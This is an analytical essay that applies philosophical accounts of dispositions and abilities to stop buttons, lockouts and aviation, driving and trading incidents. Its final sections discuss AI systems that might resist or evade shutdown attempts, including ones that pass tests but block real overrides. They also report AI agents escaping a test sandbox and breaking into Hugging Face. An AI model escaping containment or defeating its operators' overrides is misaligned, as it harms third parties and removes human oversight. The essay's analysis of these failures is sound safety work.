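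Applying Choi's account to the stop button first requires deciding which conditions are ordinary. Suppose they are those of a normal working day, when the supply is under normal load and the controller responds. The circuit then keeps its disposition even during a breaker or controller fault, because it would close the valve if normal conditions returned. It loses the disposition when its fuse blows, because the fuse is inside the circuit and Choi's restriction covers only conditions outside the thing. But one could reply that the ordinary conditions for an *emergency* stop are emergencies, much as the ordinary conditions for a lifeboat include a sinking ship. On that reading, the circuit lacks the disposition in all three cases. Choi's account doesn't determine which reading applies at the waterworks. The people who use the words "stop button" have to decide, and a maintenance team that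 tests the button on normal working days may not use the words as the operator does.

### Succeeding when she tries

On Michael Fara's 2008 analysis, someone has the ability to do a thing in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do it when, in those circumstances, she tries. Fara thought that dispositions survive masking, so abilities do too. In an example from J. L. Austin, a gust of wind carries away a good golfer's putt. The golfer could sink such putts before the gust and still can afterwards.

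If the controller is like the gust, it has only interfered, and the operator is still able to stop the line. The breaker case seems the same from her side, since nothing about her has changed. The same is probably true of the blown fuse, unless it stays blown for so long that failing becomes normal for her. On Fara's analysis, the most generous of those considered here, she can truly say "I can stop the line" even when the button has not worked for two minutes.

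Fara also counted indirect methods as trying. People rarely fall asleep by willing it, he noted, but he often can by closing his eyes and doing long division in his head. Vetter objects that such a loose notion of trying credits people with abilities they lack. She can't jump three metres high, but if getting on a trampoline counts as trying, she would succeed if she tried. By the same standard, an operator with a dead button might count as trying to stop the line by sending for an electrician, and she would eventually succeed.

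Vetter adds that having one way of trying that works doesn't make a person disposed to succeed whenever she tries. A bridge might break if a helicopter were dropped on it, but that doesn't make it disposed to break under stress in general. Similarly, even if the waterworks has a hand valve that always stops the line, that doesn't show that an operator who presses the button instead is likely to succeed.

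### A suitable proportion of cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman abandoned the attempt to analyze dispositions with a single conditional in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). They argued that any such analysis faces five problems besides finks and masks. One of them is Achilles' heels. A sturdy brick may have a single weak spot where a blow would shatter it. A blow there is a fair test of fragility, but the brick isn't fragile, because it would survive nearly every other blow.

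Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. Each case specifies a precise version of the stimulus, such as a fall onto tiles from one metre or a fall onto carpet from two metres. The required proportion depends on the conversation, and is higher when people call something "fragile" on a building site than in a china shop. Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that the cases must be as specific as possible, which is more precise than Manley and Wasserman suggest.

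This means we don't have to say what would happen in one chosen case. The stop circuit has the disposition to close the valve if it would do so in a large enough share of all possible presses, even if it would fail in a few because the breaker trips or the controller interferes. A circuit with a blown fuse has a weaker claim to the disposition because, in its current state, it would fail in every case.

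But we could also ask about presses during serious faults, and the share that work might then be small. Manley and Wasserman's formula can be applied to either range of cases, with opposite results for the same button, and it doesn't specify which range a safety reviewer should use.

### Are abilities dispositions at all?

Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that abilities don't behave like dispositions, however one analyses dispositions. One of their examples is Usain Bolt, who has the ability to run 100 metres in world-record time but nearly always fails when he tries. A disposition has to show itself fairly reliably when nothing interferes, so he has no disposition to run that fast when trying. They also mention Anthony Kenny's view that a single performance could establish the ability to push one's wife across Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow along a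 tightrope.

This objection is a reason not to rely on the word "able" in a safety report. If an operator stopped the line in one out of ten serious faults, ordinary speakers might well agree that she was able to do it, as they would about Bolt. The waterworks needs something closer to the reliability that dispositions have.

Other abilities don't depend on trying. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter describes how she slows her bicycle and keeps her balance on a wet road without deciding to. An experienced operator's hand might likewise reach the button before she has formed any intention to press it. She would be exercising an ability, though perhaps not a disposition to stop the line *when she tries*. This matters less for the button, since the wiring responds in the same way whether or not she meant to press it.

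The coma patient is harder to explain on the dispositional view. Betty would raise her arm if she tried, because she could try only if she were awake. But she can't raise it while she is in the coma. Fara answered that nothing has a disposition to respond to a stimulus it can't undergo. He said that a rubber ball nailed to a wall is no more disposed to bounce than to melt when dropped. Randolph Clarke replied that this makes a ball's bounciness depend on a nail, which seems wrong.

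Vihvelin instead answered that an ability can be a bundle of dispositions and that Betty lacks some of them, such as the disposition to form intentions in response to her desires. But Vetter and Jaster suppose that the coma leaves all of these mechanisms intact and only prevents the mental states that would trigger them. Betty still can't add 279 and 315 in her head. They conclude that an able agent must be able to *start* the action, which a glass never has to do. Someone who inspected the operator's skills and the circuit's wiring could therefore find nothing wrong, even though she couldn't begin to press.

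Philosophers who study knowledge have tried to define an ability as a disposition to do something successfully when one does it at all. Vetter and Jaster show that this definition is too broad. If Bolt ran 100 metres in under five seconds, he would do so successfully, but he can't run that fast. Likewise, an operator whose stop button doesn't work would meet the definition of being able to stop the line, because anyone who stops the line has succeeded in stopping it.

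A definition they quote from John Greco is more useful here. It ties an ability to an environment and requires a high rate of success across the nearby possible situations in that environment. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, also explains abilities by success across a sufficient proportion of possible situations. This keeps the counting of situations from Manley and Wasserman's account but drops the problematic assumption that abilities are dispositions.

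### Global and local abilities

Whittle distinguishes two kinds of ability that the verdicts so far have treated as one. A *global* ability is an ability to succeed in a suitable share of a wide range of circumstances, and a *local* ability is an ability to succeed in specified circumstances. Her character Sally can sing, but she freezes whenever her aunt is in the room. Sally has the global ability to sing but lacks the local ability to sing-when-her-aunt-is-present. Whittle uses the hyphens to show that the aunt's presence is part of the ability itself. A person can also have a local ability without the global one. Someone who nearly always fails at a five-foot jump might clear it whenever one lucky set of circumstances recurs.

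She reads Fara's phrase "in circumstances C" with this in mind. The operator has the ability to stop the line, and the controller fault is the circumstance in which she has it. It doesn't follow that she has the ability to stop-the-line-during-a-controller-fault. Fara's analysis supports only the first claim, if it lets the operator's disposition depend on how she does in many situations, most of them without a fault.

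Local abilities come in degrees. *Fairly local* ones fix some of the circumstances and let the others vary. *All-in* ones fix everything that matters about the agent, the surroundings and the stimulus. Whittle argues that nothing can mask an all-in local ability. To have one, a person must reliably succeed in cases where all of these are the same. If a blocker is present, it is one of the fixed circumstances and stops her every time, so she lacks the ability rather than having one that is masked.

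A single failure doesn't always show that the operator lacks the ability. Whittle allows for chance by asking what the person would *standardly* do. If a relay works on nine presses out of ten in exactly these circumstances, the operator can have the local ability even when an unlucky press fails. Vetter and Jaster make a related point. If a coin slips from someone's fingers, it would be strange to conclude that he had been unable to pick it up.

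Fairly local abilities can be masked. Whittle's example is cyanide mixed with an antidote, which is harmless to nearly everyone but might kill a person with a rare allergy to the antidote. Suppose the button at the waterworks failed in only one serious fault out of fifty, because the controller misbehaved. The operator would then have the ability to stop the line during serious faults, and it would be masked in that one fault. If the controller misbehaved in every serious fault, she would not have that ability at all, so nothing would be masked.

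Whittle thinks this distinction explains why philosophers have disagreed about masks for so long. Those who say that wood in a vacuum chamber is still disposed to burn are thinking of the global disposition. Those who find this odd have started to think about burning-in-a-vacuum, which the wood isn't disposed to do. She thinks the first group is nearer the truth, because in everyday talk we usually mean global dispositions. This everyday usage is misleading for an emergency stop. Whittle drew the distinction for a debate about moral responsibility, where she argues that local abilities are more relevant.

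Whittle's treatment of finks is further from Lewis's. She imagines an otherwise ordinary oven that is never switched on, and whose "on" switch would set off a built-in self-destruct mechanism. On Lewis's analysis, the oven seems to be disposed to heat food, since it would do so if someone switched it on and it kept its heating parts. Whittle says that it lacks the ability to heat food while the mechanism is in working order. Saying that the oven can heat food as long as the mechanism stays inactive doesn't help, because the mechanism can't stay inactive when someone switches the oven on.

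The breaker on the overloaded supply is a milder version of the oven case. It is true that the button works as long as the breaker holds, but during the fault the operator's own press trips the breaker. Whittle's verdict is the one to use for deciding whether she has control, and Lewis's for finding the part that needs repair.

Some blockers are permanent. Fara discusses a wooden barrel nailed to the floor of a restaurant. He argues that being nailed down has become "a way of life" for the barrel, so it has lost its disposition to roll. Whittle says that the barrel considered without its nails is still disposed to roll, as other barrels are and bricks are not, whereas the barrel together with its nails isn't. Whittle adds that even the barrel with its nails may be disposed to roll in one special case, when an earthquake has loosened them.

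If the controller has interfered in every serious fault since the works installed it, Fara's argument suggests that the operator has no ability to stop the line in such faults, not even a masked one. But the nails hold the barrel every day, while the controller interferes only during faults, so on Mondays she seems as able as anyone. Using Whittle's vocabulary, a reviewer can state both facts and add that the stop circuit itself needs no repair.

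The table gives the verdict that each theory seems to imply once the fault has begun, before she presses.

| Theory and what it is about | Breaker will trip | Controller will reopen the valve | Fuse has blown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis: the stop circuit | Has the disposition | Lacks it, unless the stimulus excludes opposing commands | Lacks it |
| Vihvelin's 2004 formula: the operator alone | Unable | Unable | Unable |
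| Choi, with Mondays as ordinary: the stop circuit | Has the disposition | Has the disposition | Lacks it |
| Fara: the operator | Able | Able | Able, unless the loss is lasting |
| Manley and Wasserman, counting all presses: the stop circuit | Has the disposition | Has the disposition | Lacks it |
| Whittle, global ability: the operator | Able | Able | Able, unless the loss is lasting |
| Whittle, local ability in this kind of fault: the operator | Unable | Unable | Unable |

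### A thousand attempts

Suppose there are 1,000 possible attempts to stop the line (the figures here are invented). Of these, 980 happen in routine conditions and succeed 99 per cent of the time. The other 20 happen during serious faults and succeed 10 per cent of the time.

Routine: 980 × 0.99 = 970.2 successes

Faults: 20 × 0.10 = 2 successes

All attempts: 972.2 ÷ 1,000 = 97.2 per cent

On Manley and Wasserman's account, the relevant figure is 97.2 per cent if the stimulus is simply a press. Whittle's notion of a global ability gives the same figure. On Choi's account, the figure is 99 per cent if routine conditions are the ordinary ones. It is 10 per cent for Whittle's fairly local ability to stop-the-line-during-a-serious-fault, and for an ability that Greco would tie to that environment.

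Lewis's analysis doesn't use any of these rates, because it concerns one press at one time, assuming the circuit keeps its connection. If a tripping breaker caused all 18 failures during the faults, the circuit had the disposition on each of those occasions. An all-in local ability doesn't depend on a rate across different situations either. If the two successes came when the load on the supply happened to be light, the operator had the all-in ability only on those two occasions.

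The overall rate barely depends on how well the button works in a fault. If the button never worked in a fault, the rate would fall only from 97.2 to 97.0 per cent. An average of this kind can therefore rank the wrong button higher, as it did with the chancy relay and the vulnerable fuse.

A defender of Manley and Wasserman could reasonably reply that the context of a safety review makes faults the relevant cases, which brings their account to the same 10 per cent as Whittle's. But the reviewer then has to choose the range of cases before anyone works out the rate, and decide what rate is high enough. A sprinter who broke the record in one race out of ten would certainly be able to break it, but a waterworks whose button stopped the line in one serious fault out of ten would need another way to stop it.

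## How do lockouts take an override away?

So far, the stop button at the waterworks has failed because something went wrong, but an override can also fail because designers intended it to. A lockout disables or ignores an operator's command under set conditions. Designers build lockouts because a command that is harmless in one state can be dangerous in another. Ground spoilers, for example, are panels on an airliner's wings that rise after landing to destroy the remaining lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. If they rose fully when the aircraft was fifty feet above the ground, it would drop. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards, which slows an aircraft on the ground but could make it uncontrollable in the air.

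Suppose the waterworks installs a high-pressure pump on the dosing line, and its engineers calculate that closing the valve against full pressure could burst a pipe. They add a lockout to the controller. A sensor measures the pump's speed, and the controller discards any stop signal while the speed is above a limit. The operator's stop command therefore has no effect until the pump slows to that limit.

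On most days this protects the pipe. But if the pump runs out of control and puts too much chemical in the water, the lockout will last as long as the overdose does, even though every part of the lockout is working correctly. A burst pipe is still a danger, but a smaller one than the overdose. A lockout can also do harm when the condition it senses is a poor guide to the danger, as in an accident at Warsaw in 1993.

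### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in a storm and ran off the end of the runway. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the conditions for using the braking devices. The ground spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers needed both shock absorbers to compress, whatever the wheel speed.

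Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed this if the runway was long enough. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. But the wind had shifted, and they touched down with about 18 knots of it behind them, against a limit of 10. The aircraft came down fast and on its right wheels, with its wings still producing lift. The flight recorder gave these times:

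| Time (UTC) | Event | Distance along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main wheels touch down | 770 m |
| 15:33:51 | Nose wheel touches down | 1,028 m |
| 15:33:52 | Crew select full reverse thrust | 1,113 m |
| 15:33:57 | Left main wheels touch down and the lockout ends | 1,525 m |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers are fully extended | 1,680 m |
| 15:34:02 | Reversers reach full power | 1,900 m |
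| 15:34:19 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots | 2,800 m |

It hit an embankment 90 metres further on. The Main Commission estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop.

A rough calculation, which is not in the report, suggests how much the delay mattered. An aircraft slowing steadily from speed v at a rate a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop. The average deceleration after landing was about 2.1 metres per second squared, and the aircraft was moving at 84.4 metres per second when the crew selected reverse. If braking at that average rate had begun at once, it would have stopped at about this point:

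1,113 + 84.4² ÷ (2 × 2.1) ≈ 2,810 metres

That is almost exactly the length of the runway. The estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the same formula gives about 3,020 metres when applied from the actual end of the lockout, while the commission's figures imply 3,110. Even so, the aircraft would probably have reached the embankment slowly, if at all.

The report is inconsistent about the wheel brakes, which the pilot also tried without success after the first touchdown. According to its description of the braking system, neither condition applies to the wheel brakes, which require only that the wheels turn faster than a fraction of a reference speed. But according to its account of the landing, the brakes could not work until the wheels reached 72 knots. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a short account by the research group RVS, puts the delay at 13 seconds for the wheel brakes and nine for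 the other devices.

The Main Commission found that in an emergency the crew was "unable to override the lock-out". But it named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, because the cockpit displays showed the tailwind and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. It treated the design as another influence on their actions.

The pilots were flying by hand, so the automation they could not override was the lockout itself. Moving the levers did not disable the spoilers or reversers, which rules out a fink. They were intact and worked once the lockout ended, so this looks like a mask. It was arguably also an emergency-triggered loss, because the storm wind that made hard braking urgent also contributed to the fast, one-sided touchdown that kept the lockout on. Both labels can apply, since "mask" describes how something blocks a response and "emergency-triggered" describes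 what caused the block.

Both labels can be disputed. The lockout is on during every flight, so the wind only prolonged it. And someone who follows Lewis in describing the stimulus carefully could deny that anything masked the spoilers. They were disposed to extend when the pilots selected them with weight on both main gears, and they did extend once that condition was met. But the pilots needed spoilers that would extend on a wet runway at 160 knots with one gear barely touching. The rule was also partly circular, because the spoilers were there to destroy the lift that was keeping the left shock absorber from compressing.

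### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed near Bishoftu soon after take-off. Pilots trim this aircraft by changing the angle of its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. They can do this with switches that run an electric motor or by turning a wheel by hand. A program called MCAS could also move the stabiliser to push the nose down, based on readings from a sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the wing. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, lists the probable cause as MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down because of false readings from this sensor.

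In this case the pilots impose the lockout themselves. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* summarises the procedure Boeing issued after an earlier crash. Pilots were to counter unwanted nose-down movements with the electric trim switches and then, if necessary, disconnect the trim motor with another switch and turn the trim wheel by hand. Disconnecting the motor stops MCAS from moving the stabiliser, but it also takes away the pilots' electric trim.

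The wheel then has to move the stabiliser against the force of the air. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, was also responding to the false readings and did not reduce thrust. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft accelerated towards 340 knots, leaving the pilots with excessive forces on the control column and the trim wheel. Air loads rise roughly with the square of airspeed. All else being equal, the load at 340 knots is about 1.85 times the load at 250 knots, since (340 ÷ 250)² ≈ 1.85.

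The air load looks like a mask, because the wheel's connection to the stabiliser was intact and the resistance came from outside. Like bubble wrap, it could be partial, since the wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up. It was also emergency-triggered, because the false readings that set off MCAS, and so gave the pilots a reason to turn the wheel, also kept the thrust high, which helped make the wheel hard to turn.

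The order of the pilots' steps seems to have mattered, which counts against calling this a fink, since a fink would defeat the attempt however they made it. According to AIN (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board argued that if the pilots had countered MCAS with electric trim, as the procedure required, the column forces would have stayed controllable even after they disconnected the motor. If so, the pilots had a working override and did not make full use of it. The Ethiopian report, by contrast, called the activation of MCAS "unrecoverable". One could still argue that this was a fink if the attempt to override MCAS is the whole procedure, because that includes disconnecting the motor, so the attempt removed a powerful means of undoing what MCAS had done.

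The two agencies also disagree about the sensor. The NTSB concluded that its vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird, and complained that the final report left out the evidence for this. The cause of the false readings makes little difference to the classification, which depends more on whether the pilots knew how airspeed affects the force needed to turn the wheel. According to AIN, the NTSB noted that the draft report had not examined that question. Pilots who know about this mask in advance may be able to avoid it by reducing thrust, or by trimming electrically before they disconnect the motor.

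### UN Regulation No. 157

A lockout can also take effect only when the operator acts. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows this in cars with automated lane keeping, which steer and control their own speed at up to 130 kilometres per hour. According to the introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules add conditions. Steering overrides the system only if the driver applies enough force for long enough to rule out an accidental movement, and the threshold depends partly on whether she appears to be paying attention. Braking overrides it if she brakes harder than the system is braking.

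Paragraph 6.3.6 makes an exception to these rules. The effect of the driver's input on any control "may be reduced or suppressed by the system" if the system has detected "an imminent collision risk due to this driver input". The paragraph permits manufacturers to build this feature but does not require it. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), later supplements to this version, up to June 2025, concern other matters, such as data recording and lane changes by heavy vehicles.

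The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour, or 36.1 metres per second, this includes any stationary obstacle in the car's path within the following distance:

36.1² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 130 metres

At 60 kilometres per hour the distance is about 28 metres.

This lockout is the closest to a fink of those considered here, because the driver's own input triggers it. Whether it is strictly a fink depends on the car, since the clause specifies a result and leaves the mechanism to the manufacturer. If software stops passing the driver's steering to the wheels, it breaks the connection and so removes her override, as a fink does. If her steering still reaches the wheels but a motor pushes back, the motor masks her override. As at the waterworks, though, software that ignores a signal is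 hard to classify.

The clause lets the system ignore a driver only when the danger comes from her input, not merely because the system would have steered differently. But the system might detect that danger and miss a greater one. Suppose a load slides off the lorry ahead, and the driver steers towards the next lane because she would rather scrape the car there than hit the load. The system detects the other car and suppresses her steering. If it has not detected the load, it has followed its rule and blocked her best option.

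Another paragraph of UN Regulation No. 157 allows the system to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the imminent collision risk has gone. The emergency triggers this limit before the driver does anything. If the system or the car has a severe failure, the manufacturer may also use different override rules, which it must declare and independent assessors must check. In Whittle's terms, "at any time" describes the driver's global ability. Her local ability to override the system just before a collision, or during a severe failure, depends on how the manufacturer designed the car.

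In June 2026 a UN forum also adopted rules for fully autonomous vehicles. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum amended about 90 existing regulations to cover these vehicles, including vehicles without traditional driver controls. In a car without a steering wheel or pedals, a passenger has no steering or braking override for a lockout to take away.

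### Does the classification change the repair?

At the waterworks, the way to repair a fink was to protect the connection, and the way to repair a mask was to remove the obstacle. The Main Commission recommended the second kind of repair when it asked Airbus to study whether crews could use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even if the usual conditions were not met. A duplicate cable from the levers to the spoilers would not have helped, because the lockout would have blocked that command too.

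For the 737 MAX, reducing thrust would have reduced the obstacle. A switch that disconnected MCAS but not the pilots' electric trim would have kept them connected to the stabilizer. Either could have helped, so a design team could make changes without first settling whether the case was a mask or a fink. The distinction matters more in a car. A driver might overcome a motor that pushes back if its designers limited its force, but could not steer by turning the wheel harder if software ignored it.

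When the lockout is only a line of software, the distinction between breaking a connection and blocking one often makes little difference to the repair, because the engineer edits the same rule either way. Instead of removing the lockout or adding a way round it, she may do better to improve the test that controls it. At Warsaw, a more sensitive test of whether the aircraft had landed might have released the spoilers sooner while still keeping them locked in flight. But a test that is too easy to satisfy could release them in the air.

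### When an override should fail

Some overrides should fail because the operator would be wrong. A pilot might pull a lever at the wrong moment, or a driver might knock the steering wheel while reaching for a bag. The danger may also depend on something the operator cannot see, such as the pressure in a pipe.

To decide whether a lockout is worth having, consider only the commands that it would refuse. Let p be the share of those commands that would have been right, W the average harm from obeying a wrong one, and R the average harm from refusing a right one. The lockout reduces harm overall if:

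(1 − p) × W > p × R

This is the same as p < W ÷ (W + R). Suppose an overdose at the waterworks is ten times as bad as a burst pipe, so W is 1 and R is 10. The lockout is then worth having only if fewer than one in eleven of the refused presses would have been right.

An operator's general record is a poor guide to p. She might be right 99 per cent of the time and still be wrong about nearly every press that the lockout refuses, if most of those presses come from her brushing against the button while the pump is at speed. If she makes most of them when the pump has run out of control, she will usually be right about them.

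In normal flight, almost any command for full reverse thrust is a mistake, so p is close to zero and W is enormous, which is a strong argument for a lockout in the air. Just after touchdown p rises sharply, but the Warsaw lockout did not release the reversers until both shock absorbers had compressed. The Main Commission concluded that the crew had the false impression that both main gears were on the runway, so the sensors were more accurate than the pilots on that point. But once the crew had decided not to abandon the landing, they were right that they needed to brake.

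Designers can sometimes prevent accidental commands without refusing deliberate ones. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 suggests requiring a double press to switch lane keeping off. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, propose fourteen design rules, which include deferring to people and using the "minimum viable technology assertiveness". Applied to lockouts, these rules seem to favour a warning or a second press wherever that would be enough. But a second press takes time and gives little protection against an operator who is confident but mistaken.

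At the waterworks, the engineers could let a second, deliberate press close the valve despite the pump's speed. The operator might then burst a pipe, but she could stop an overdose. The engineers would also have to check the standards for emergency stops before letting any other function block the button.

### When the system reacts to the attempt

The lockout on the pump responds to the pump's speed, whether or not anybody presses the button. Lewis's sorcerer does nothing until somebody strikes the glass, and then he acts because he wants it to survive. An automated system could work similarly if it detected an operator trying to stop it and acted to keep its task going. Paragraph 6.3.6 of the lane-keeping regulation permits a limited version of this, in which the system reacts to the driver's attempt in order to prevent a collision. Researchers also test whether AI agents resist or get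 around attempts to stop them.

A system that can distinguish a test from a real attempt is harder to check than the breaker on the overloaded supply. The breaker trips because of the current, so an engineer who reproduces the load in a test will see it trip. The system might accept the override in every test but block it during a fault.

It is also harder to repair. If the breaker is the only problem, a second button on a separate circuit solves it. If the system reacts to attempts, it may react to the second button too. That button helps only if the system cannot interfere with it at all, or cannot do so within the five seconds the valve takes to close.

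## Can an operator override a machine that acts faster than she can?

A stop button can be useless even when nothing interferes with it, because the harm may come too soon. The finks that Lewis settled on in *Finkish Dispositions* work by cutting short a process that takes time, such as the build-up of electric charge, tiny cracks or annoyance.

An override is a process too, and most of it happens in the operator. She has to notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene and press the button, and then the machine has to stop. The override can fail even if nothing interrupts this process, because it may finish too late.

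### Twenty seconds against fifteen

Suppose a fault begins at time zero. An override prevents the harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to halt < time until the harm

Suppose the waterworks adds a second, faster dosing line that feeds a small tank. Its stop button cuts the power to a pump, which takes 4 seconds to run down. Fifteen seconds after a fault begins, the overdosed water leaves the tank and nobody can call it back. The operator needs 6 seconds to notice the reading, 8 to decide that it is real and 2 to reach the button and press it:

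6 + 8 + 2 + 4 = 20 seconds

The pump stops every time she presses the button, so the button would have a perfect maintenance record, but each time the water has already been gone for five seconds.

A better button wouldn't solve the problem, because the operator's own steps would take 16 seconds even if the pump stopped instantly. She could decide faster instead. If she learned to press the button as soon as the reading jumped and check the reading afterwards, deciding might take 2 seconds, and the total would fall to 14. The works would then have to accept some needless stops.

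The deadline matters less when harm builds up gradually. Suppose the tank is large enough to dilute the first few seconds of overdosed water, and the danger comes from letting the fault run for ten minutes. Water starts leaving the tank at 15 seconds and the pump stops at 20, so the operator lets through 5 of a possible 585 seconds' worth, less than 1 per cent. Pressing this late would not help if the first glass of water were enough to poison someone.

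### Stopping the line and stopping it in time

The operator of the fast line can stop the pump, but not before the water leaves the tank. Being able to stop the pump is different from being able to stop it in time, and the machine's speed removes only the second ability.

The machine's speed doesn't make the operator's ability to stop the pump finkish, because the button stays connected to the pump throughout. It doesn't mask that ability either, because when she presses the button, the pump slows to a stop as it normally would.

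The operator is able to stop the machine, but not *in time*, and the speed of the fault does not mask an ability to do so. A mask blocks a response that would otherwise occur, and she would need 20 seconds even if nothing interfered with her. She would succeed if the fault were slower, but only because the deadline would be later, and the deadline is part of what the ability is. Similarly, a runner who needs 12 seconds for 100 metres doesn't have a masked ability to run it in ten, even though he could cover 80 metres in that time.

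Lewis's reformed analysis seems to give the same answer. If the operator kept her eyesight and training, and the circuit kept its wiring, the pump would still stop at 20 seconds. No property of either would make it stop within 15 seconds. So the operator never had the ability to stop the pump in time, and a fink could not have removed it.

As an exception, suppose most faults on the fast line take a minute to do any harm, and only a power surge shortens this to 15 seconds. On an ordinary day, the operator can stop a typical fault in time. The surge causes an emergency-triggered loss of that ability by shortening the deadline, even though she and the button haven't changed.

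The fast line partly resembles the wire on Lewis's slower electro-fink, which conducts for a moment when touched but not long enough to electrocute anyone. The line similarly stops, but not within 15 seconds. Lewis could call the wire's disposition finkish because the wire would have delivered a fatal current if the machine had not interfered. But nobody could give the operator her missing five seconds by disconnecting something from the dosing line.

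It can be hard to say which response an everyday word refers to. Lewis gave an example, which he credited roughly to Daniel Nolan, of a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish is disposed to end up broken if struck, though not in the way fragile things usually break. Lewis said he had no idea whether calling it fragile would be false or merely misleading. The same doubt arises if a manager says the operator "can override" the fast line. The claim is true of the pump, but anyone who hears it will probably take it to be about the water.

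### Knight Capital

In practice, deciding can take much longer than eight seconds. On 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later penalised the firm, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new software to only seven of the system's eight servers. On the eighth, customer orders triggered code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders to the market after filling the customers' orders.

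From 212 customer orders, the system made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. On average, that is:

4,000,000 ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,480 trades per second

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million per minute

The second figure is rough, because the loss came from shares that Knight had accumulated and then had to dispose of. Still, it gives some idea of how much money the firm lost for each minute someone spent thinking.

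Nobody could veto trades one by one at that rate, but somebody could presumably have disconnected the system. The SEC said Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on *when* to disconnect a malfunctioning system, which suggests they were able to do it. If so, Knight could have stopped the trading at any point, and the delay came from working out what was wrong.

Senior staff noticed early that an unusually large position was building up in one account, but that account held shares from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares had come from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits the firm had set. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so the same trading that made an override urgent delayed the information staff needed to decide on one. This resembles an emergency-triggered loss, except that the emergency slowed the override instead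 of disabling it.

The technicians then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old code was on those servers too, and incoming orders now triggered it there, which made the problem worse. This shows a risk in repairing a fast machine before stopping it. A repair depends on the right diagnosis, while disconnecting the system would have stopped the orders whichever server was to blame. The attempted repair wasn't a fink, though, because it didn't change the technicians' ability to disconnect the system.

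The SEC's findings suggest that bad procedures were part of Knight's problem, and 45 minutes was arguably plenty of time to step in. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. But speed made the bad procedures far more expensive. A clerk who made the same mistake by hand, at one trade every ten seconds, would have made 270 trades in 45 minutes. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

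### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, an attack was over before the people who could have stopped the attackers knew about it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The technical report that OpenAI later published gives these times:

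| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after OpenAI repairs an internal service that agents had compromised |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
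| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI finishes shutting down the family of models mainly responsible |

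OpenAI began stopping the runs six days after the break-in at Hugging Face. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies' teams made contact. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI could stop the agents at their source but didn't know about the attack, while Hugging Face, which had detected it, could only defend its own systems.

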